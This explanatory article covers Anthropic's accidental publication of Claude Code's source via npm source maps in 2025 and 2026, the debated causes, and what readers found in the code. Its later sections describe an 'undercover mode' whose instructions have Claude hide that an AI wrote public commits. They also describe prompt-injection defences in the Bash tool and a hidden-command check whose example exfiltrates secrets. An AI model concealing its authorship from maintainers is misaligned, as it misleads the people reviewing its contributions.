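# The exposure of Claude Code's source code through npm source maps, 2025 and 2026

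## How the February 2025 package gave away its source code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In a terminal, a developer describes a task in plain language, and the program reads files, edits them and runs commands under the direction of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic keeps the program's source code private but has twice published it by accident, first in February 2025, with the tool's public debut, and again in March 2026. The codebase was far larger the second time, at about half a million lines according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Each time, a source map made the code reachable, without any break-in, through a package that Anthropic itself had uploaded to npm, the public registry from which developers download JavaScript programs. A source map is a debugging file that links the compact code on a user's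 machine to the readable code that programmers wrote.

On both occasions, Anthropic exposed the harness, the software around a language model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permission checks. When a developer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test, for example, the harness sends Claude the request, a list of the available tools and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. Claude replies with an action, such as a command to run the test. The harness checks whether the user allows that kind of command and, if so, runs it on the user's machine and sends the output back to Claude, which picks the next action. The loop continues until Claude requests no more actions.

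Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, where the company keeps the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Neither package contained the weights, so a reader of the source could study how Anthropic steers Claude but could not run Claude. The harness still has commercial value. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that some of Claude Code's ability comes from the harness, not the model, and that a competitor could use the code to improve its own product.

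### From source files to an npm package

Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript in which the programmer also declares what kind of value each variable holds. Users do not normally receive the TypeScript files. Before a release, a build tool converts them to plain JavaScript, merges them with third-party libraries into one file (bundling), then strips out comments and spacing and shortens names (minification). The resulting file runs the same way but is smaller and hard to read, which suits a company that wants to keep its source private.

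The developer then publishes the result with npm, which packs the chosen files into a compressed archive and uploads it to the registry under a name and version number, such as 0.2.8. When someone runs the install command, npm downloads the archive and unpacks it on their disk, where they can read every file.

The `files` field in a project's `package.json` lists what to include in the archive, and the `.npmignore` file lists what to leave out. InfoQ (2026) recommended using both to avoid publishing a source map by accident, along with the command `npm pack --dry-run`, which shows the archive's contents before upload.

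### What a source map holds

Minified code is also hard for its own developers to debug. When the program crashes, the error report points to a column far along a very long line, where the names are meaningless. A source map lets a debugger translate that position back into a line of the original file. Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2024), the standard for these files, gives this kind of debugging as the purpose of the format.

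A small invented example shows how it works. The original file, `src/price.ts`, contains one function:

```ts
function memberPrice(price: number): number {
  // Members pay 10 percent less.
  return price * 0.9;
}
```

After the build, users receive this:

```js
function a(b){return b*.9}
```

And the build tool can also write a source map:

```json
{
  "version": 3,
  "sources": ["src/price.ts"],
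  "sourcesContent": ["function memberPrice(price: number): number {\n  // Members pay 10 percent less.\n  return price * 0.9;\n}\n"],
  "mappings": "AAAA,cAEE"
}
```

The `sources` field lists the names of the original files. The optional `sourcesContent` field holds their full text in the same order, with `\n` marking each line break. The `mappings` field uses a compressed notation to link positions in the generated code to positions in the original files.

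Each letter in that notation stands for a number from 0 to 63, which a computer stores as six binary digits. Under Ecma International's specification, the first digit shows whether the value continues in the next letter, the last shows whether it is negative, and the middle four hold the value. A stands for 0, or 000000, so `AAAA` is four separate zeros. The letter c stands for 28, or 011100, and its middle digits, 1110, make 14. E stands for 4, or 000100, and its middle digits, 0010, make 2.

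Each of the four values in a group has a fixed meaning. All counts start at zero. In this example, the values in `cAEE` are offsets from the position given by `AAAA`.

| Meaning of the value | `AAAA` | `cAEE` |
|---|---|---|
| Column in the minified line | 0 | 14 columns further on |
| Which file in `sources` | 0 (`src/price.ts`) | the same file |
| Line in the original file | 0 | 2 lines further down |
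| Column in the original line | 0 | 2 columns further right |

The first group links the start of the minified code to the start of `src/price.ts`. The second links the word `return`, at column 14 of the minified line, to the same word on the third line of the original. A map for a real program has many more of these groups, separated by commas, or by a semicolon where the minified code starts a new line.

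If `sourcesContent` is filled, recovering the source requires none of this arithmetic. The field contains the original text, including comments, so a person can copy each entry into a file with the matching name from `sources`. The GitHub account ukgorclawbot-stack published a short script that did this to the 2026 package, and its loop reads only those two fields. If Anthropic had left `sourcesContent` empty, the map would have revealed file names and positions but not the code.

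The minified program already contains all the logic, but the source map adds information that minification removes. In the example above, the multiplication by 0.9 survives minification, as would any plain text that the program has to send somewhere, including a system prompt. The comment, the function's name, the type declarations and the division into files are lost. No tool can restore them from the minified line, and a reader would have to do a lot of guessing to replace them across a large program. *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (CodePawl, 2026) is therefore only partly right that a patient reader can always work backwards from the minified bundle and that a source map merely makes the job trivial.

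A map can reach the user in either of two ways. Usually it is a separate file, and the minified code ends with a comment that gives its address. The address can also be a data URI, which contains the data itself instead of pointing to it. The program file then ends in something like this, with the rest of the map running on as one very long string of letters:

```js
//# sourceMappingURL=data:application/json;base64,eyJ2ZXJzaW9uIjoz...
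```

Programmers call this an inline source map. When its `sourcesContent` field is filled, the program file contains the complete original source, which anyone can read after one extra decoding step. The usual safeguards do not prevent this. A rule in `.npmignore` against files ending in `.map` has no effect when no such file exists, and the `files` list has to include the program file for the package to run. In a list of the archive's contents, the only hint would be the file's size.

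### The preview release and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* called the tool a "limited research preview". The limit applied to use, since users had to log in with an Anthropic account before Claude would answer. Anyone could download the package from the public npm registry.

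According to the GitHub user rokku-c, Anthropic had minified and lightly obfuscated the program, but someone noticed that the company had built the public package with its development settings. The program file was about 22 MB because it contained an inline source map, from which anyone could recover the source. Anthropic then deleted the old packages very quickly and fixed the problem in version 0.2.9. This is the fullest surviving account of the fault, and it consists of a few sentences in Chinese in *Claude Code (Research Preview)*, on the front page of a copy of the code.

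Anyone who installed the package could see the inline map in the published file. The file's size also fits, because such a map repeats the text of the whole program, including libraries, and encoding it in a data URI makes it about a third longer. The use of a development setting is inferred from the file, but it is likely, because inline maps are a convenience for programmers working on their own code. A release configuration with one wrong option would have produced the same file, as would a correct configuration that someone bypassed that day. The package doesn't show which of these happened or who made the mistake.

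The sources also conflict on which versions were affected. rokku-c placed the fault "before" version 0.2.8 and wrote that Anthropic deleted the packages "before" 0.2.8, which, read strictly, would exclude 0.2.8 itself. But the recovered code is labelled 0.2.8, and the reported fix came only in 0.2.9, so rokku-c probably meant "up to and including 0.2.8". Another copy, from rianma, in *Claude Code (Research Preview)*, has the same label, but it adds little evidence because its introduction is nearly identical and both copies evidently descend from one repository. Noqta (2026) names 0.2.8 and 0.2.28 as the versions with full source maps. If 0.2.28 had one, the fix in 0.2.9 did not last, though neither rokku-c's account nor the surviving copies give any sign of that. Settling the question would require the original archives.

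The evidence that Anthropic withdrew the affected packages is much stronger. Nolan, InfoQ and CodePawl all report the withdrawal, and the person who had extracted the code mentioned it in a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. None of these sources gives a date. However, one participant in the thread had just cloned the extracted code from GitHub, and GitHub took the main repository down after a copyright notice of 10 March. The removal from npm must therefore have come within roughly two weeks of the launch.

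### The copies that survived

By then the deletion could no longer undo the exposure, because removing a version from the registry does not remove it from machines that have already installed it. Daniel Nakov, a developer known as dnakov on GitHub, extracted the source from version 0.2.8 and put it in a public repository. Nakov did further work in a separate project, anon-kode, and the note at the top of rianma's copy still points to that project. GitHub counts both surviving copies as 96.9 percent JavaScript and 3.1 percent TypeScript. The TypeScript share is low for a TypeScript program, probably because the copies include the bundled program file, or library code from the map, alongside Anthropic's own, much smaller source.

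Other developers soon built on the exposed code. One project, OpenAGI, described itself as based on "the TypeScript code extracted from the official Claude Code package", a line that Anthropic (2025) quoted in a copyright notice against it. OpenAGI had removed the login step, but its users still needed a key to Anthropic's paid service because only the harness had leaked, not the model.

CodePawl wrote that after Anthropic had pulled the package, someone recovered the source from the undo history of Sublime Text, a text editor. The report is secondhand, dates from a year later, and names no developer. It is technically plausible, because an editor keeps earlier contents of an open file in memory. The map was inline, so a person who had opened the program file had the entire source in the editor's memory, even if an update then replaced the file on disk. With a separate map file, this would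 have worked only for someone who had opened the map. CodePawl is not very reliable, however. The same post lists another exposure around September 2025, without a version number, whereas Axios counted the March 2026 exposure as the second.

The spread of the code can be measured only in part. Acting on the notice of 10 March from Anthropic (2025), GitHub took down Nakov's repository and every copy made from it through GitHub, 438 repositories in all. That figure is a minimum because it excludes downloads to private machines and fresh uploads under other names, and at least two copies of the 0.2.8 source have stayed online. It also does not show how many people read the code, since copying a repository on GitHub takes one click. None of these accounts gives a download figure for the affected versions of the npm package, and most people who installed them in the first days presumably wanted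 to try the tool and never opened the file.

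## What version 2.1.88 contained and how it came to be published

Thirteen months after the preview release, Anthropic uploaded another source map with Claude Code. Version 2.1.88 of the npm package contained the minified program and the source map in a separate file named `cli.js.map`.

VentureBeat (2026) dated the upload to the morning of 31 March 2026, while *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 30 March. Both can be right if the release came shortly after midnight in New York, when it was still 30 March in California, where Anthropic is based. At 4:23 am Eastern time on 31 March, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, announced the find on X and linked to an archive of the code. Within hours, developers had copied it to GitHub. Anthropic had pulled the package by the time alex000kim (2026), a developer who spent that morning reading the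 source, wrote about it.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic removed version 2.1.88 from npm at first. Heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed it from the registry and replaced it with a clean version. But a Hacker News commenter noticed that Claude Code now gave 2.1.87 as the latest version, although npm's website still listed 2.1.88. About four hours later, another commenter found that Anthropic had marked 2.1.88 as deprecated, with the message "Unpublished". Deprecating a version on npm only attaches a warning, and anyone can still download the files. Either the removal came later, or the first reports mistook a change of default version for a removal. In both cases, the map probably stayed available for some hours after Shou's post.

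### Sizes and counts

Reports give the size of the map as either 59.8 MB or 57 MB. The two figures agree, because 59.8 million bytes is 57.0 binary megabytes of 1,048,576 bytes each. The 57 MB figure comes from CodePawl, whose post also lists the file `main.tsx` at 785K. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) lists the same file at 803,924 bytes, or 785 binary kilobytes of 1,024 bytes each, so CodePawl evidently used binary units throughout.

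The 2025 program file was about 22 MB, including the encoded source map. Decoding shrinks the map by a quarter, so the decoded map was at most 16.5 MB. The 2026 map was at least three and a half times as large.

Most reports give about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. Heise attributed both numbers to the description of a GitHub copy, and BestHub's *Claude Code Source Leak Exposes 1,906 Files* (2026) discusses the same copy. Many of the reports may therefore repeat one count, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than independent counts would be. Axios and Nolan give 500,000 lines, which is presumably the same number rounded.

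The other line counts differ more. A Hacker News participant got about 400,000 lines with scc, a tool that counts code separately from comments and blank lines. This agrees with 512,000 if comments and blank lines make up the remaining fifth or so. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* (2026) gives 600,000 lines without explaining how they were counted, and nothing else supports that figure.

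*Claude Code Exposed* (bits-bytes-nn, 2026) gives the highest file count, over 4,600, and contrasts it with the roughly 279 files in Anthropic's official GitHub repository. The post does not explain what the count includes. The most likely reason it is so high is that it includes third-party code, since the map also lists files from libraries bundled into the program. If so, the post was wrong to describe all 4,600 files as Anthropic's proprietary engine.

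Some published line counts for parts of the program are wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* describes a query engine of about 46,000 lines, and Martin's *Claude Code's Source Code Leaks Via npm Source Maps* gives the base tool definition 29,000 lines. CodePawl lists `QueryEngine.ts` at 46K and `Tool.ts` at 29K, but those are file sizes. bits-bytes-nn counted 1,295 lines in `QueryEngine.ts`. Somebody evidently read kilobytes as thousands of lines, and others copied the mistake.

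Even the better counts do not cover Anthropic's whole codebase, because a bundler includes only the files that the program needs, which normally leaves out the tests. The counts may also include code that Anthropic's programmers did not write themselves. Hacker News readers found oddly repetitive code with an import named `_c`, and some suspected that a tool had generated it. The compiler for React, the library behind Claude Code's terminal interface, uses that name, so some files had probably gone through it before the map recorded them.

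The map contained some code that the published program did not. Anthropic's build process strips certain internal features from the public version. alex000kim found that one such function, meant for Anthropic's staff, shrinks to almost nothing in public builds, but the map still had the original file in full. Nobody could have recovered that code from the minified program.

### In the map or behind a link

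Reports also disagree on where the readable source was. alex000kim and CodePawl wrote that it was in the map itself. According to Axios, the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, which InfoQ identified as Cloudflare's R2 service. Martin wrote that the map listed the files and that each one was publicly accessible on R2.

The full text was certainly in the map, since the ukgorclawbot-stack script recovers it from there without a second download.

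The evidence that the map contained a link is much weaker. AkitaOnRails and NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* (2026) both took the claim from the news site The Register. Axios and InfoQ made the same claim without quoting the address or the part of the map that contained it. The source map format has no field for an archive, although a link could appear in the source text.

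Shou's post linked to an online archive, and a Hacker News participant referred to "the R2 link" when predicting takedowns. Reporters may have mistaken the link in the post for one in the source map. R2's standard public addresses do not name the account holder, so no one could tell from the address alone whether the archive belonged to Anthropic or to someone who had already unpacked the map.

Both accounts could still be true, as NodeSource supposed. Anthropic would then have made a second mistake by leaving a storage bucket open, which withdrawing the npm version would not have fixed, but no one has published evidence of an open bucket.

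### Explanations of the cause

The map could reach users only if the build wrote it and the packing step let it into the archive. InfoQ, BestHub and Noqta's *Claude Code Source Map Leak* (2026) concentrate on the packing step, where no rule in `.npmignore` or the `files` list kept the map out. Some gap of this kind must have existed, since the file was in the archive, but it does not explain why the map was published in this release in particular. One Hacker News participant described spending two weeks searching minified code from eleven versions, 2.1.74 to 2.1.87, to trace bugs. That search would have been pointless if those packages had contained a map, so either the build normally wrote no map or something normally removed it before publication.

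The same objection applies to the claim that Bun's default settings caused the exposure. Bun is the toolkit Anthropic uses to bundle and run Claude Code. InfoQ, Noqta and AkitaOnRails all wrote that it generates source maps unless a developer turns them off. None of them offers evidence for this, and if an unchanged default were enough, earlier releases would have contained maps too.

A more specific theory is that Bun bug no. 28001 caused the exposure. Bun's web server is supposed to withhold source maps when a developer sets `development: false`, but the bug made it deliver them anyway. The developer who had reported the bug suggested this explanation on Hacker News as a "guess", and NodeSource then presented it as fact. According to AkitaOnRails, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug had nothing to do with Claude Code, which is a terminal program and does not use that server.

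Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and so has an interest in the answer, but the proposed fix supports it. *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles* (robobun, 2026) changed one file of Bun's own code, which is part of the web server. The bug made source maps available to browsers visiting a site and would not have put a `.map` file into an npm package.

The most direct explanation came from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who wrote on X that the release process included a few manual steps and that the team had missed one, but did not say which. Engineer's Codex reported that Cherny called it a developer error and ruled out a tooling bug, but blamed "the process, the culture, or the infra" rather than any individual. Cherny was in a position to know, and a missed step explains why this release differed from those before it. It is also compatible with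 a missing exclusion rule, since someone would then have had to remember to keep the map out.

Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, suggested to Nolan that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Paz, who was judging from outside the company, also offered a different explanation, that a strict process "wasn't in place" and a single misclick had been enough. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed the safeguards. It has the release records, but also a reason to deny a bypass, which is the more embarrassing explanation. Its denial fits Cherny's account, because a person can forget a manual step without bypassing any safeguard, and the safeguards that did run may not have included a check for source maps.

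Some people on social media also speculated that an insider had leaked the code deliberately. alex000kim thought this unlikely, and no evidence for it has emerged.

### Whether both exposures had the same cause

BestHub described the 2026 exposure as a repeat of the 2025 mistake. The two errors had the same outcome, but their known details differ.

| | February 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the map | Inside the program file | In a separate file, `cli.js.map` |
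| Reported error | Development settings in the public build | A missed manual step in the release |
| Effect of a rule against `.map` files | None | Would have kept the map out |

Bun's ownership does not connect the two events either. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, as a comment in Tao of Mac (2025) from that time confirms. AkitaOnRails and NodeSource incorrectly date the purchase to late 2024. Bug no. 28001 is irrelevant to both events.

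Both releases probably lacked an automatic check that searched the finished archive for readable source. Such a check would have caught either map, and a limit on file size might have too. Anthropic has not described its release checks for either version, so this is an inference from the fact that both packages were published.

### A second exposure or a third

CodePawl counts at least three exposures, while Axios counts two. CodePawl's count depends on the supposed exposure of September 2025, for which its post gives no link or copy of the code. InfoQ also wrote that the March 2026 exposure was "reportedly the third instance", but it mentions only "earlier versions in 2025" without specifying them.

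Noqta's claim about version 0.2.28 cannot refer to the September event. Claude Code had passed version 1.0 by the middle of 2025, so 0.2.28 belongs to the preview period, months before September. Noqta counts 0.2.8 and 0.2.28 together as one earlier incident and the 2026 exposure as the second. A map in 0.2.28 could reasonably count as a separate exposure, since it would have come after the fix in 0.2.9, but Noqta offers no evidence that 0.2.28 contained one.

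Two exposures are well documented, one in February 2025 and one in 2026, but the evidence for a third, in September 2025, is weak. In the long Hacker News discussion of the 2026 exposure, participants who recalled a precedent mentioned the February 2025 exposure or anon-kode, the project that followed from it. Claude Code had far more users by September than in February, so an exposure then should have left more traces, but none has turned up.

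Some of the confusion comes from counting different incidents. alex000kim called the source map Anthropic's second accidental exposure "in a week", because days earlier the company had left internal files about an unreleased model open to the public. Those files were unrelated to Claude Code's npm package.

### Packaging after March 2026

No further exposure of Claude Code's source appears to have come to light since March 2026, and Anthropic has changed what the npm package delivers. The company already recommended a standalone installer over npm when the exposure happened. VentureBeat urged readers to switch because of a separate incident, in which attackers had put malware into axios, a networking library that Claude Code uses. Anyone who installed Claude Code through npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC on 31 March might have downloaded the malware.

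On 17 April, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.1.113 replaced the bundled JavaScript with a native binary, a program file compiled for one type of computer. Users still run the same npm command, which now fetches the binary for their computer as an additional package, such as `@anthropic-ai/claude-code-darwin-arm64` for recent Macs. Anthropic (2026) explained that npm now installs the same binary that the standalone installer already used. It did not present the change as a response to the exposure.

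The new format makes a repeat of the March error less likely, because the package no longer has a JavaScript program with a map beside it. The code is still not secret, because Bun makes the binary by joining the minified JavaScript to its own runtime, and much of the text inside remains searchable. In July, Willison (2026) ran `strings`, a command that prints the readable text in a file, on an installed copy of Claude Code and found the label "Bun v1.4.0", a version that Bun's developers had not yet released. Willison took this as convincing evidence for Sumner's statement that Claude Code had switched to a new version of Bun, rewritten in the programming language Rust, in version 2.1.181 on 17 June.

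## What developers found in the recovered code

Claude Code's prompts survive minification, so developers could read them without a source map. *Unminified prompts and tool definitions for Claude Code* (streamich, 2025), a file saved on GitHub, contains prompts from version 0.2.9, from which Anthropic had reportedly removed the map. Some functions in the file have readable names, such as `getFilePathsAffectedByCommand`, while others are still called `jZ` or `R0`, so someone had evidently worked from the minified program and renamed the parts they understood. The prompts in the exposed version, 0.2.8, were probably much the same, since it came just before 0.2.9.

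### The prompts and tools of early 2025

Much of the system prompt is about keeping Claude brief and cautious. Claude should answer in fewer than four lines, and in one example it answers "2 + 2" with just "4". It must not assume that a software library is available, and it must not commit changes (save them to the project's history) unless the user asks. After finishing a task, it should run the project's own checks. An instruction to refuse work on malicious code appears at both the beginning and the end. When Claude refuses, it should not explain why, since that "comes across as preachy and annoying". The program then adds the working folder, the operating system, the date and the model's name to the prompt.

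Each tool definition gives Claude a name, a description and a list of inputs. `View` reads up to 2,000 lines of a file, and `Bash` runs a command and returns up to 30,000 characters of output. `Bash` blocks 17 commands, nearly all of them programs that connect to the internet, such as `curl` and web browsers. Its description gives the reason as prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The description also gives inconsistent time limits, stating that Claude can set a limit of at most 10 minutes but that a command without a set limit stops after 30 minutes. At least one of these numbers was probably out of date, so even text that Anthropic was actively using could describe the program incorrectly.

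Besides the main conversation, the program sent Claude small side requests. One was for a description of a command in five to ten words, and another was for a list of the files that a command had read or changed. A third helped with permissions. Users could allow all commands with a given prefix, such as `git diff`. Before running a new command, the program had Claude identify its prefix and check whether it concealed a second command. If Claude found one, the program asked the user for approval even when the prefix was allowed.

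The addresses in these prompts are public and are for bug reports and documentation. The 2026 code shows clearer connections to Anthropic's internal systems. AkitaOnRails found that it contained the address of a staging server (a test copy of a service) and tools that only employees could use.

### What recorded requests already showed

In August 2025, the developer Mario Zechner published *cchistory*, which describes a way to track changes in the prompts between versions. Claude Code sent its web requests through the standard function `fetch`, which Zechner replaced with a version that also saved each request and reply to disk. To study an old release, Zechner's tool downloaded it from npm, sent Claude the word "hello" and recorded the system prompt and tool definitions. Outdated releases normally quit at startup, so the tool first removed the function responsible. Minification gave that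 function different names in different versions, so Zechner located it by its error message.

Running each version was necessary because the program assembles its prompts from pieces. Between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67, Anthropic stopped telling Claude to explain complicated commands before running them, stopped sending a list of the project's files with every conversation, and replaced the broad rule about malicious code with one that allowed defensive security work. The recordings also showed that Haiku, a smaller Claude model, handled the side requests, which were writing conversation titles, writing the joking messages users saw while waiting, and checking commands for hidden ones. The text of that check had barely changed since version 0.2.9, except that one harmless example of a hidden command was replaced with one that tried to send a file of secrets to an outside server.

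The source maps added other kinds of information, depending partly on how Anthropic disables features. Anthropic can use a build-time flag to leave a feature out of the public program, or a runtime flag to include the code and control from its servers whether the program uses it.

| | Recorded requests | Minified program | Source map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts, as sent | Yes | In pieces | In pieces |
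| Original names, comments and file structure | No | Very little | Yes |
| Code switched off by a runtime flag | No | Yes, but hard to read | Yes |
| Code left out by a build-time flag | No | No | Yes |
| How Anthropic's servers process a request | Only the reply | No | No |

The prompts were the least secret part of either exposure. The source map was most useful for learning about features that had never run on a customer's machine, but the code is also least conclusive about those features. A feature flag shows that someone wrote a feature and could turn it off, but not that Anthropic planned to release it.

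### The main loop and memory in 2026

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, traced the program's central loop to a function named `queryLoop()`. The same function runs whether a person uses Claude Code in a terminal, in a code editor or from a script. When Claude requests several actions at once, the program can run file reads in parallel, but it runs actions that change something one at a time. The loop must have been active, since the program could not work without it.

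Most of the complexity comes from the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Before every request to Claude, the program can shorten the conversation in up to five steps, starting with the least disruptive:

1. It replaces very long tool results with references to them.
2. It cuts older parts of the history.
3. It makes smaller cuts, with an optional method that takes account of text already cached on Anthropic's servers, which is cheaper to reuse.
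4. It shows Claude a condensed view while keeping the full history on disk.
5. If the conversation is still too long, it asks Claude to write a summary.

Feature flags control the second and fourth steps and part of the third, so not every user necessarily had all five.

According to alex000kim, a comment dated 10 March 2026 beside the code for the last step records that summarizing had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, wasting about 250,000 requests a day worldwide. Anthropic's programmers then made the program give up after three failures. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, and they can't use the code to check the figures, which come from Anthropic's own measurements.

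Claude Code keeps notes between sessions in ordinary text files. AkitaOnRails described an index, `MEMORY.md`, which stays in the context window and contains only short pointers to other files. Claude opens those files when it needs them and treats their contents as hints that may be out of date. Liu and colleagues found that a model chooses up to five relevant files by scanning their headings. Many other systems search by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Searching by headings is cruder, but users can read and correct everything the program stores.

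A process called autoDream tidies these notes in the background. It starts when at least 24 hours and five sessions have passed since the last run and no other copy is running. A second agent then reads the notes, merges in new information from logs and past conversations, and deletes facts that proved wrong. It also keeps the index under 200 lines. *Inside Claude Code* listed autoDream as a potential future feature, so its presence in the code is weak evidence that ordinary users had it.

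Readers of the code disagreed about where Claude Code puts the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, the file in which users write standing instructions for a project. AkitaOnRails wrote that the program inserts them into the system prompt. Liu and colleagues traced the code and found that they go into a user message. Their account is better supported because they identified the function that does this. They also noted that Claude may fail to follow instructions in `CLAUDE.md`, whereas the program itself enforces permission rules.

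### KAIROS, the always-on agent

KAIROS, an unreleased mode, would let Claude Code keep working in the background instead of waiting for the user to type something. At regular intervals the program would send Claude a short "tick" prompt, and Claude would either act or go back to sleep. AkitaOnRails found tools for sending files and phone-style notifications to the user, and for watching pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. KAIROS would postpone any action that would hold up the user's work for more than 15 seconds. It would also keep a daily log.

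Liu and colleagues added that KAIROS would check whether the user was looking at the terminal and act more independently when the user was away. They also noted that sleeping longer saves money because every tick requires a paid request, but after five minutes without a request the cached prompt expires and the next one costs more.

This is a lot of detail for an abandoned experiment. alex000kim thought that revealing such plans hurt Anthropic more than revealing the code, because competitors could now respond to the plans. But alex000kim found it hard to judge how far along KAIROS was, and Liu and colleagues could not confirm that it was active in any production version. AkitaOnRails wrote that the tools specific to KAIROS were missing from the public build. Anthropic was probably serious about developing an always-on agent in March 2026, but the code does not establish that a release was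 close.

Readers of the code drew different conclusions about the plans for Buddy, a virtual pet for the terminal. alex000kim took it for an April Fools' joke. AkitaOnRails, citing dates in the code, described a planned teaser in the first week of April and a full launch in May.

### Undercover mode and Capybara

Undercover mode is for Anthropic employees who use Claude Code on public projects. The file `undercover.ts`, about 90 lines long, adds instructions to the system prompt about what Claude may write in commit messages and pull requests. The instructions, which AkitaOnRails quoted at length, forbid codenames, unreleased version numbers, internal project names and Slack channels. They also forbid co-author lines, the phrase "Claude Code" and "any mention that you are an AI".

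The build process removes the mode from the public program, so customers never ran it. It was on by default for employees, and the program turned it off only when it recognized an internal project. Employees could force it on but not off. It was therefore probably in use, although the code does not show how often.

alex000kim reported that many Hacker News commenters saw the mode as a way to conceal AI authorship. Volunteer maintainers of an open-source project would receive code written by Claude with no sign in the contribution that Claude wrote it. The mode can also be read as a way to protect trade secrets, since an employee testing an unreleased model might not notice that Claude had put its codename in a public commit message. A comment in the file supports this reading, explaining that there is no off switch because the mode "guards against model codename leaks".

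Secrecy explains most of the list. It could even explain the ban on co-author lines, if such a line named an unreleased model. But "Claude Code" is the name of a public product, and saying that an AI wrote the change would reveal no codename. Anthropic's programmers may have preferred an overly broad rule to relying on Claude's judgment about what was secret. Whatever the motive, the instructions conceal AI authorship. Employees could still disclose Claude's part themselves, so finding out how many unlabelled contributions resulted would require a study of their public contributions.

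The same instructions give Capybara as an example of a model codename that Claude must not mention. AkitaOnRails also listed Fennec, for Anthropic's Opus model, and Numbat, for a model still in testing. The instructions give Tengu as another model codename, but AkitaOnRails took it to be the name of the Claude Code project. That seems right, because names of Claude Code's own settings, such as `tengu_attribution_header`, begin with it. The mention of Capybara confirms that Anthropic used the name and wanted to keep it private, but doesn't show what the model could do or when it would be released.

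### Decoy tools

Claude Code had a measure against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. It could include a field in its requests to have Anthropic's server add definitions of fake tools to the system prompt. According to alex000kim, the fake tools were meant to corrupt the data of a competitor that recorded Claude Code's traffic to train its own model.

Claude Code would send this field only from its terminal program, when connected directly to Anthropic, and only if a build-time flag and a runtime flag were both on. The code does not show how Anthropic had set the runtime flag. Someone recording requests as Zechner did could have checked whether their own copy sent the field, but the recording would not have included the decoys, because the server adds them after the request arrives. A competitor would have seen at most their effect on Claude's replies, and the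 size of any effect depends on the server.

A second defense, which applied only to Anthropic's employees, replaced the text Claude writes between actions with a summary, so that a recording would contain less of its reasoning. alex000kim thought both measures were easy to get around and that Anthropic's real protection was legal.

### Detecting frustration

Claude Code looks for signs of frustration by comparing a user's message with a fixed list of English swear words and phrases such as "this sucks" and "so frustrating". Many readers found it funny that an AI company would use such a simple method. alex000kim defended it as faster and cheaper than asking a language model.

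Matching against a word list is also less accurate. The list includes "awful" and "horrible", so a calm request to tidy up an awful function would count as frustration, while a polite complaint that used none of the listed words would not. alex000kim did not mention any flag on the feature, which suggests it was active. The word list does not show what Anthropic did with the results.

### Checking that the client is genuine

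Claude Code could also attach evidence that a request came from the official program. The JavaScript put five zeros into a header, a line of information sent with the request. Bun then replaced the zeros with a short value calculated from the request. Bun calculated this value in its own compiled code, so the source map showed where the value went but not how it was produced.

The check related to a pricing dispute over outside tools that let people use Claude through a Claude Code subscription, which could be cheaper than paying for each request. According to alex000kim, Anthropic sent legal threats to one of these tools, the open-source agent OpenCode, ten days before the exposure, and OpenCode removed its built-in Claude login.

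A build-time flag controlled the check, and Anthropic could also switch off the whole header remotely. AkitaOnRails wrote that the server would reject a request that still contained the zeros, while alex000kim left the question open. According to a comment in the code, the server tolerated unknown fields in the header, which is a reason for caution about AkitaOnRails's claim. That comment could have been out of date, and only a test against the server at the time could have shown what it accepted.

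### What scholars did with the code

Liu and colleagues made one of the most detailed studies of the exposed version. They sorted their evidence into three levels: statements in Anthropic's documentation, claims they could trace to particular files, and reconstructions from outside analyses or patterns in the code. They treated the files as the strongest evidence of how the program works and used the documentation to explain its purpose. For example, Anthropic had reported that users approve about 93 percent of permission requests, which helps explain why the program has several other safeguards, including rules that always block certain actions and an optional classifier that judges whether an action is safe. Liu and colleagues also mention several flaws that security researchers reported in the permission system. Anthropic fixed four of them within weeks of disclosure, but Liu and colleagues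 do not say whether it fixed one other.

The paper mainly compares Claude Code with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant used through messaging apps. Claude Code checks each action the model takes, on the assumption that the model itself might cause trouble. OpenClaw relies more on controlling who may send it messages. Both designs suit their settings, since a coding agent usually has one user at a keyboard, while an assistant on a messaging network may receive messages from strangers.

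Liu and colleagues also repeat an outside estimate that only 1.6 percent of the code makes AI decisions, while the rest supports them. They call it an estimate but still use it to argue that Claude Code leaves most decisions to the model. The loop is visibly simple, which supports the argument without the number. Any percentage depends on which lines someone counts as decisions.

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared eleven harnesses part by part, without ranking their performance. They found that none used a general-purpose framework for building agents, and none searched code by embeddings. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, differed most in safety and memory. Codex has built-in sandboxing for three operating systems, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach, while Claude Code's sandbox is optional. Codex also has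 an agent that maintains memories across sessions.

Barbaste and colleagues compared the July 2026 release of Codex with Claude Code's source from March, the only version they had. By July, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206. They warned that the current version of Claude Code might differ and that feature counts go out of date within weeks. Codex's code had nearly doubled in three months. Their findings about overall structure are more reliable than any claim that Claude Code lacked a particular feature in July.

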